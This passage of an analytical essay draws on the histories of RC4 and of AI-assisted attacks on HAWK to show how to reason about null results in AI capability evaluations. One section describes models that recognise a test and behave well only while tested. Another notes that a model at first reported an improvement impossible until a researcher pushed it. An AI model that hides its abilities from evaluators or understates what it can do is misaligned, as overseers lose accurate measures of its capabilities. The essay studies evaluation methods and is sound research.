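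Kaur then supposes that nobody can afford more than 100,000 trials. For a failure rate p, halving the odds takes about ln 2 / (p/2) clean trials. Setting this equal to 100,000 gives p ≈ 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, even 100,000 clean trials don't halve the odds, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other evidence.

The boundary depends on how much each trial costs and which rates are being compared. At $10 a run, 100,000 trials cost $1 million, which is a lot for one test but possible for a large developer. Short chat queries cost far less, and with a million of them the boundary would fall to 1.4 in a million. The comparison is also demanding, because the evaluator has to tell a rate from half that rate. If the alternative is that the model never fails, 520 clean trials multiply the odds of a one-in-1,000 rate by 0.59 instead of 0.77. That is stronger evidence, but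 someone who initially thought the one-in-1,000 rate was 50% likely would still think it about 37% likely.

### Better tests and larger tests

A safety evaluation is in effect a distinguisher, because it is meant to tell a dangerous model from an acceptable one. A null result is informative only if the two models would have behaved differently in the test.

Kaur gives an invented example in which a skilled team gets a dangerous model to misbehave in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable model in 10%. If one campaign fails to elicit misbehavior, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. It would take about 4,400 clean trials with ordinary prompts to get as much evidence about the one-in-1,000 rate. Enlarging the test adds evidence only in proportion to the number of trials, while better elicitation can make the dangerous model misbehave hundreds of times as often.

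But a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough if the team fails almost as rarely against acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign gives a ratio of only 0.67, and five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one in the earlier example. Similarly, RC4's testers learned almost nothing about the bias in the second byte from longer single streams.

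To use this calculation, an evaluator must know how often the procedure succeeds on a model that definitely has the dangerous ability. Kaur points out that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report this rate. The success rate on an acceptable model is even harder to find, because someone must first establish that the model is acceptable.

### Trials that are not independent

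These calculations all assume that trials are independent. A cryptanalyst can get an independent sample by restarting the cipher under a new random key. Test prompts, however, often come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse similar ones.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The likelihood ratio then rises from 0.77 to about 0.93. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but correlation always makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety.

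Such results can be hard to interpret. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic did not report how many of these were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of risky prompts but not the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience.

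The same problem affects expert testing. If an expert tries 100 approaches and bases each on the model's last reply, Kaur counts the 100 attempts as one trial. A second trial would require someone to start again without knowing what the first expert had learned.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would correlate the results of all the trials. A cipher does not have this problem, because it produces the same keystream for a given key and IV whether or not anyone is testing it.

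Suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well throughout. A clean result then has a probability of at least 50% even if the model is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio (dangerous to safe) can't fall below 0.5. Someone who starts at even odds can't get below a one-in-three probability that the model is dangerous, however many clean trials they add. Trying the procedure on a reference model that doesn't hide its abilities won't expose this problem, and will make the procedure look better at telling dangerous models from safe ones than it is.

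Forecasts from elicitation probabilities have the same weakness. If a model is more careful whenever a query looks like a test, all the measured scores will be too low, and so will the line fitted to them.

Test designers can make a model less likely to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, GPT-5-series models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. But this method works best for behaviour that comes up in ordinary conversations. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network will find few real conversations to start from, and has to build an artificial test that the model may recognise.

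## Whether a cost that is out of reach stays out of reach

An estimate of how hard an attack is to carry out can be right when someone makes it and badly wrong ten years later. As happened with RC4, cryptanalysts can improve the attack, and attackers can find ways to get data that nobody expected them to have.

### RC4 from 2000 to 2015

The distinguisher that Fluhrer and McGrew published in 2000 needed about 1.6 billion bytes of RC4 keystream and revealed nothing about any message. In 2001 cryptanalysts found attacks that recover RC4 keys, but only when the cipher is used as it was in WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi. Royal Holloway, University of London, whose researchers later attacked RC4, explains that those attacks exploit the way WEP combines the secret key with the public initialization vector, so they don't work against TLS. Rose and Hawkes therefore had a reason to judge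 RC4 perfectly adequate for web encryption in 2002. Bernstein disagreed, and his list of results on stream ciphers, with entries up to 2008, calls RC4 "broken".

In 2013 a team that included Bernstein and several Royal Holloway researchers measured every bias in the first 256 bytes of RC4 keystream and used those biases to recover text from TLS connections. Their second attack used patterns that Fluhrer and McGrew had found 13 years earlier. Other researchers soon reduced the resources the attacks required.

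| Year | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.6 billion bytes of keystream | Tells RC4 from random |
| 2013 | 67 million TLS sessions, or 14 billion encryptions of one secret | Recovers the secret |
| 2015 | About 67 million encryptions of a password | Recovers the password |
| 2015 | 1.2 billion encryptions of a login cookie | Recovers the cookie 94% of the time; takes 75 hours |

The password attack needs less data partly because people choose predictable passwords, while a login cookie is random.

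The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS standard, banned RC4 from every version of TLS in February 2015, five months before researchers at KU Leuven announced the 75-hour attack. Popov (2015), in *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites*, cites what the 2013 attacks required and describes them as "on the verge of becoming practically exploitable".

Even then, Virus Bulletin's *'NOMORE' attack makes RC4 a little weaker again* (2015) judged the attack on web traffic to be "of little to no practical use", though it advised people to stop using RC4. The victim's browser had to send about 4,500 requests a second for three days, which is hard to do unnoticed. The Leuven researchers' attack on RC4 in an older Wi-Fi protocol was more convincing, because it took less than an hour.

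The amount of data available to an attacker had also grown since 2002. If each of the 1.2 billion requests was only 100 bytes long, the browser would have sent 120 gigabytes. A home connection with an upload speed of 128 kilobits a second, which was common in 2002, would have taken almost three months to send that much. Rose and Hawkes compared the data an attack needs with the data an attacker can get, but the amount an attacker can get grew as connections became faster.

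Their judgement held for the people who relied on it in 2002, because an attacker with the 2013 methods could not go back and make a 2002 browser send a cookie another billion times. It did not hold for the many people still using RC4 a decade later. According to Mantin's *Bar Mitzvah Attack* (2015), RC4 protected as much as 30% of encrypted web traffic in March 2015, a month after the ban. Many websites had recently gone back to RC4 because researchers had found practical attacks on the way TLS used block ciphers in CBC mode, and a bias that took billions of samples to exploit looked like the smaller problem. Mantin also turned another RC4 weakness, published in 2001, into an attack that recovers parts of messages encrypted under certain weak keys.

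### Why new keys did not help

Changing the key stops the counter-mode distinguisher, but not an attack on RC4, whose biases recur under every key. When a browser sends the same cookie at the same position in each connection, every connection gives the attacker another encryption of the same secret byte with the same keystream bias.

Changing keys more often could help the attacker. RC4's strongest biases are in the first 256 bytes of its keystream, and each new key starts a new keystream. The first of the 2013 attacks depended on these early biases and needed 67 million separate sessions. The second worked within long connections, so keeping one key for longer was no defence either.

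A limit could have worked if it had applied to the secret instead of the key. If a website had replaced each login cookie after a million requests, the attacker would have had about 1,200 times less data than the 75-hour attack used. By the inverse-square rule, the signal would have been about 35 times weaker relative to chance variation. But TLS software can't enforce such a limit, because it has no information about which bytes of a message are a cookie. The limit also wouldn't help with passwords, which people keep for years.

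### Ciphers that kept their distance

Few of the ciphers in this dispute became practical to break, as RC4 did. The best attack on SOSEMANUK known in 2012 still took more than 2^128 steps, the security level its designers had claimed. Bernstein listed no attack on SNOW 2.0, the repaired version of SNOW. By 2015 cryptanalysts had found attacks on it that were faster than trying every 256-bit key, but these took more than 2^160 steps.

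Salsa20 applies the same scrambling operation 20 times, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer of these rounds, so it is easier to see how far their attacks are from the full cipher. Bernstein's list records attacks on five rounds in 2005, six in 2006, seven in 2007 and eight in 2008. Each additional round made the work much harder, so this record was not a reason to expect an attack on all 20 rounds by 2020. The best attack on seven rounds took 2^151 operations, and the best on eight took 2^251. Searching all 256-bit keys takes 2^256, which left almost no room for a harder attack on nine rounds to be faster than that search.

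AI has not changed this so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had improved attacks on Salsa20 by less than a factor of ten. Even a tenfold improvement to the eight-round attack would leave it needing about 2^248 operations. ChaCha20, a close relative of Salsa20, is still one of the standard ciphers in TLS.

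The same model found an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. But like the earlier attack, it needs 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted under one key, which is more data than any user will ever encrypt.

Data requirements can also fall sharply, though. LEA is a lightweight block cipher with 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can recover the key of the 13-round version from fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages in under an hour on a desktop computer. Its researchers are still working out exactly how much data the attack needs and why some keys are harder to recover. If the result holds for most keys, the data requirement fell by a factor of about 2^68. SNOW's distinguisher would need only a petabyte of data if its requirement fell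 by a factor of 2^47. The full 24-round LEA remains unbroken, but when the best known attack on a cipher needs an impossible amount of data, there may be a better one that nobody has looked for.

The distinguisher for RC4 was much closer to practical than those for these ciphers. It needs 1.6 gigabytes of keystream, which an ordinary computer could handle in 2000, but cryptanalysts lacked a way to use the bias to recover a message. RC4's history is therefore strong evidence against Rose and Hawkes's claim that a weak distinguisher is harmless, but much weaker evidence against their argument that 2^95 words of keystream is too much for anyone to collect.

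### How fast a capability gets cheaper

An infeasible attack on a cipher usually becomes feasible only when someone discovers a way to improve it. Cheaper computers help slowly, and not at all if the attacker lacks the necessary data. Günther and colleagues estimated that 2^80 AES operations could have cost less than $1 million in 2025. If that price halved every two years, $1 million would not buy 2^128 operations until about 2121.

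AI capabilities get cheaper much faster. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a broad set of benchmarks and found that the cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Ruiloba Portilla also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50.

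These rates are rough. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the better-measured trends, the yearly factor was about 32,000. Leaving out a single score level, where OpenAI's expensive early reasoning model o1 distorted the trend, brought it down to 27. The table shows how long various costs would take to fall to $10,000 at three of these rates, from the cost of finding a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts at $10 each to the cost of finding one that appears once in 10 billion.

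| Cost today | Falling 9-fold a year | Falling 27-fold a year | Falling 73-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 1.5 years | 1 year | 10 months |
| $100 million | 4.2 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| $300 billion | 7.8 years | 5.2 years | 4 years |

The last row is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether such rates can continue for that long. The benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with known answers, and developers have good reason to train small, cheap models to do well on them. Breaking into a defended network may not get cheaper at the same rate.

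The rates also combine two changes that matter differently to an evaluator. Some of the fall comes from cheaper computation, which makes it cheaper to attack a model that already exists. The rest comes from new models that do the same work with fewer tokens or parameters. If a developer released a model's weights in 2025, a better model in 2026 gives attackers an alternative but doesn't make the old one more capable, and the new model's developer should be the one to catch the problem. A null result for one model can therefore stay true while becoming a poor guide to what attackers can do.

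More spending now also achieves more. AISI found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens on cybersecurity tasks as evaluations typically allow. The success rate on Irregular's hardest group of tasks rose from almost zero to about 60%. Some capabilities that nobody could have bought at any price in early 2025 are now available but expensive, and falling prices can make them affordable.

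In every period Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. On a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needed about 14 times as many tokens to match a larger model. (Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) Someone with an old, small model therefore can't catch up indefinitely by spending more on tokens. New models will bring most of what is out of reach today within reach, and evaluators will at least have a chance to test those models before release.

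### HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that an expensive AI run had found an infeasible attack, so people had to judge the run and the attack together. The attack targets HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST. *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) announced in May that NIST had advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round.

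Anthropic showed its attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the timeline in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now records the withdrawal.

Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematics on which HAWK is based. The researcher's advice was mostly about organising the work.

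A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the scheme could halve its bits of security. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry until Mythos Preview found one. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

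The attack is practical only against HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, report recovering two HAWK-256 secret keys, each within a few hours on one server. They did not attempt the attack on HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use. The table gives the number of gates (elementary logical steps) needed to recover a key for HAWK-256 and HAWK-512.

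| Version | Designers' estimate | Proven upper limit after the attack | Less certain estimate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^80.8 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^146.5 |

Anthropic says the attack effectively halves the key strength. Under the proven limits, the exponents fall by somewhat less, 28% and 37%. In the last column, which relies on assumptions about how well the algorithms perform in practice, they fall by close to half.

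Anthropic also says that the larger keys remain impractical to attack. This is clearly true at 2^108 gates and less obvious at 2^80.8, but the count leaves out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which is large for this kind of attack. On the proven figures, the attack is practical only against a version that was not meant for use, and the break of the versions meant for use is academic.

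The attack was still enough to end HAWK's candidacy. HAWK-512 was supposed to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST puts at about 2^143 gates. Users could have switched to HAWK-1024, whose proven limit of 2^182 is above the security originally claimed for HAWK-512. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that doubling the keys would fix the scheme but remove most of the reason to use it. Ducas agrees that HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete.

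AI had also helped defend HAWK a few weeks earlier. In June four researchers published a different attack, which they thought might recover keys in polynomial time, in which case larger keys would have given little protection. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with AI models and found that one of its assumptions was wrong. On a toy version of HAWK, the step that relied on this assumption succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials. When Saarinen doubled the size, it failed in all 51 trials. Further checking by people or AI models can therefore raise an estimate of the computation an attack needs, as well as lower it.

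Anthropic's project was also, in effect, a very expensive capability evaluation, and its work on AES shows that a smaller one could easily have missed the result. In the first runs, the model found nothing and reported that improving on the known attacks was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think such problems are impossible, and later sent several short messages telling it to keep looking for something worth publishing. The main idea came after three more days and several hundred million tokens. By the end, the model had written about a billion tokens, 20 times AISI's cap of 50 million, which also counts the tokens a model reads. An evaluator with that cap would probably have recorded a null result.

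The $100,000 figure doesn't include human time, and Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the AES attack and write it up. Anthropic also doesn't say how much it spent on ciphers for which the model found nothing, so the average cost per success may be higher. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers a key.

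A criminal group could afford $100,000, but attacking HAWK would have earned it nothing because nobody was using it. An evaluator who counts only what an attacker could do with the result would have to call the run harmless. But the same ability might be dangerous against another target, and Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve. If the cost of such work fell even at the slowest of Epoch AI's rates, then after a year a result like the one on HAWK would cost about $11,000.

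### Candidates and systems in use

NIST dropped HAWK from its competition over an attack that nobody can carry out against the proposed versions. Web browsers kept using RC4 for two years after cryptographers had shown how to recover messages from it. RC4 seems to have been held to a looser standard, even though its weaknesses could harm more people.

The main reason is that a deployed system is harder to give up than a competition candidate. When HAWK's designers withdrew it, no website stopped working, and NIST still had eight other candidates. Dropping RC4 meant changing browsers and servers worldwide, and for a while the obvious replacement was a mode with practical attacks of its own. Abandoning a working system because of an infeasible attack may mean moving to one with a feasible attack, a risk that doesn't arise in a competition.

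A candidate for standardization also has to compete with the alternatives. NIST only needed to decide that HAWK no longer offered enough to justify another standard, not that it was unsafe. Ducas says the designers deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and went "one step too far". Cryptographers could reasonably drop HAWK as a candidate for this reason and still tell users of an equally strong system that they had nothing to worry about.

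An attack on a new design is also stronger evidence of further attacks to come than an attack on an old one. Cryptanalysts have studied AES since the 1990s, so a slight improvement to an attack on it follows decades in which other ideas failed. HAWK had been through two years of expert review in NIST's process. A large improvement on such a young scheme suggests that people have not yet tried the obvious things, and Green notes that the HAWK attack used only well-known tools. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant standards, looked sound until researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. NIST wants to learn of such failures before anyone depends on a scheme, so Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, asked cryptographers to keep attacking the candidates.

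Classic McEliece, a public-key encryption scheme, became an international standard in 2026, and in the same year researchers published a distinguisher for its public keys. Saarinen explains that the distinguisher does not directly threaten the scheme, whose security proofs never assumed that its keys look random. The researchers also sketched a way to decrypt messages but could not test it from start to finish on keys of the relevant type. Saarinen calls the decryption attack a conjecture and has found no convincing evidence for or against it. Nobody has withdrawn the standard, which is sensible while the attack is only a conjecture, but people also kept using RC4 in 2002 despite its known biases.

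These arguments justify a slower response to a weakness in a system that people already use, but they don't justify ignoring it. In one respect they support acting sooner, because the longer a system takes to replace, the earlier its users need to act on an attack that is still infeasible. Suppose it takes m years to replace a cipher and the data it protects must stay secret for another s years. An attack on recorded traffic then has to remain infeasible for m + s years from the day the replacement begins. For a candidate that nobody has adopted, m is zero.

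An AI model before release is much like a candidate cipher, since its developer can add safeguards or delay the release without taking anything away from users. After release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still change the safeguards within days, much faster than the web could drop RC4. But if the developer publishes the weights, it can't replace copies people have already downloaded, so m has no upper limit. A cost that is out of reach on the day of release then has to stay out of reach for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even as running the model gets cheaper.
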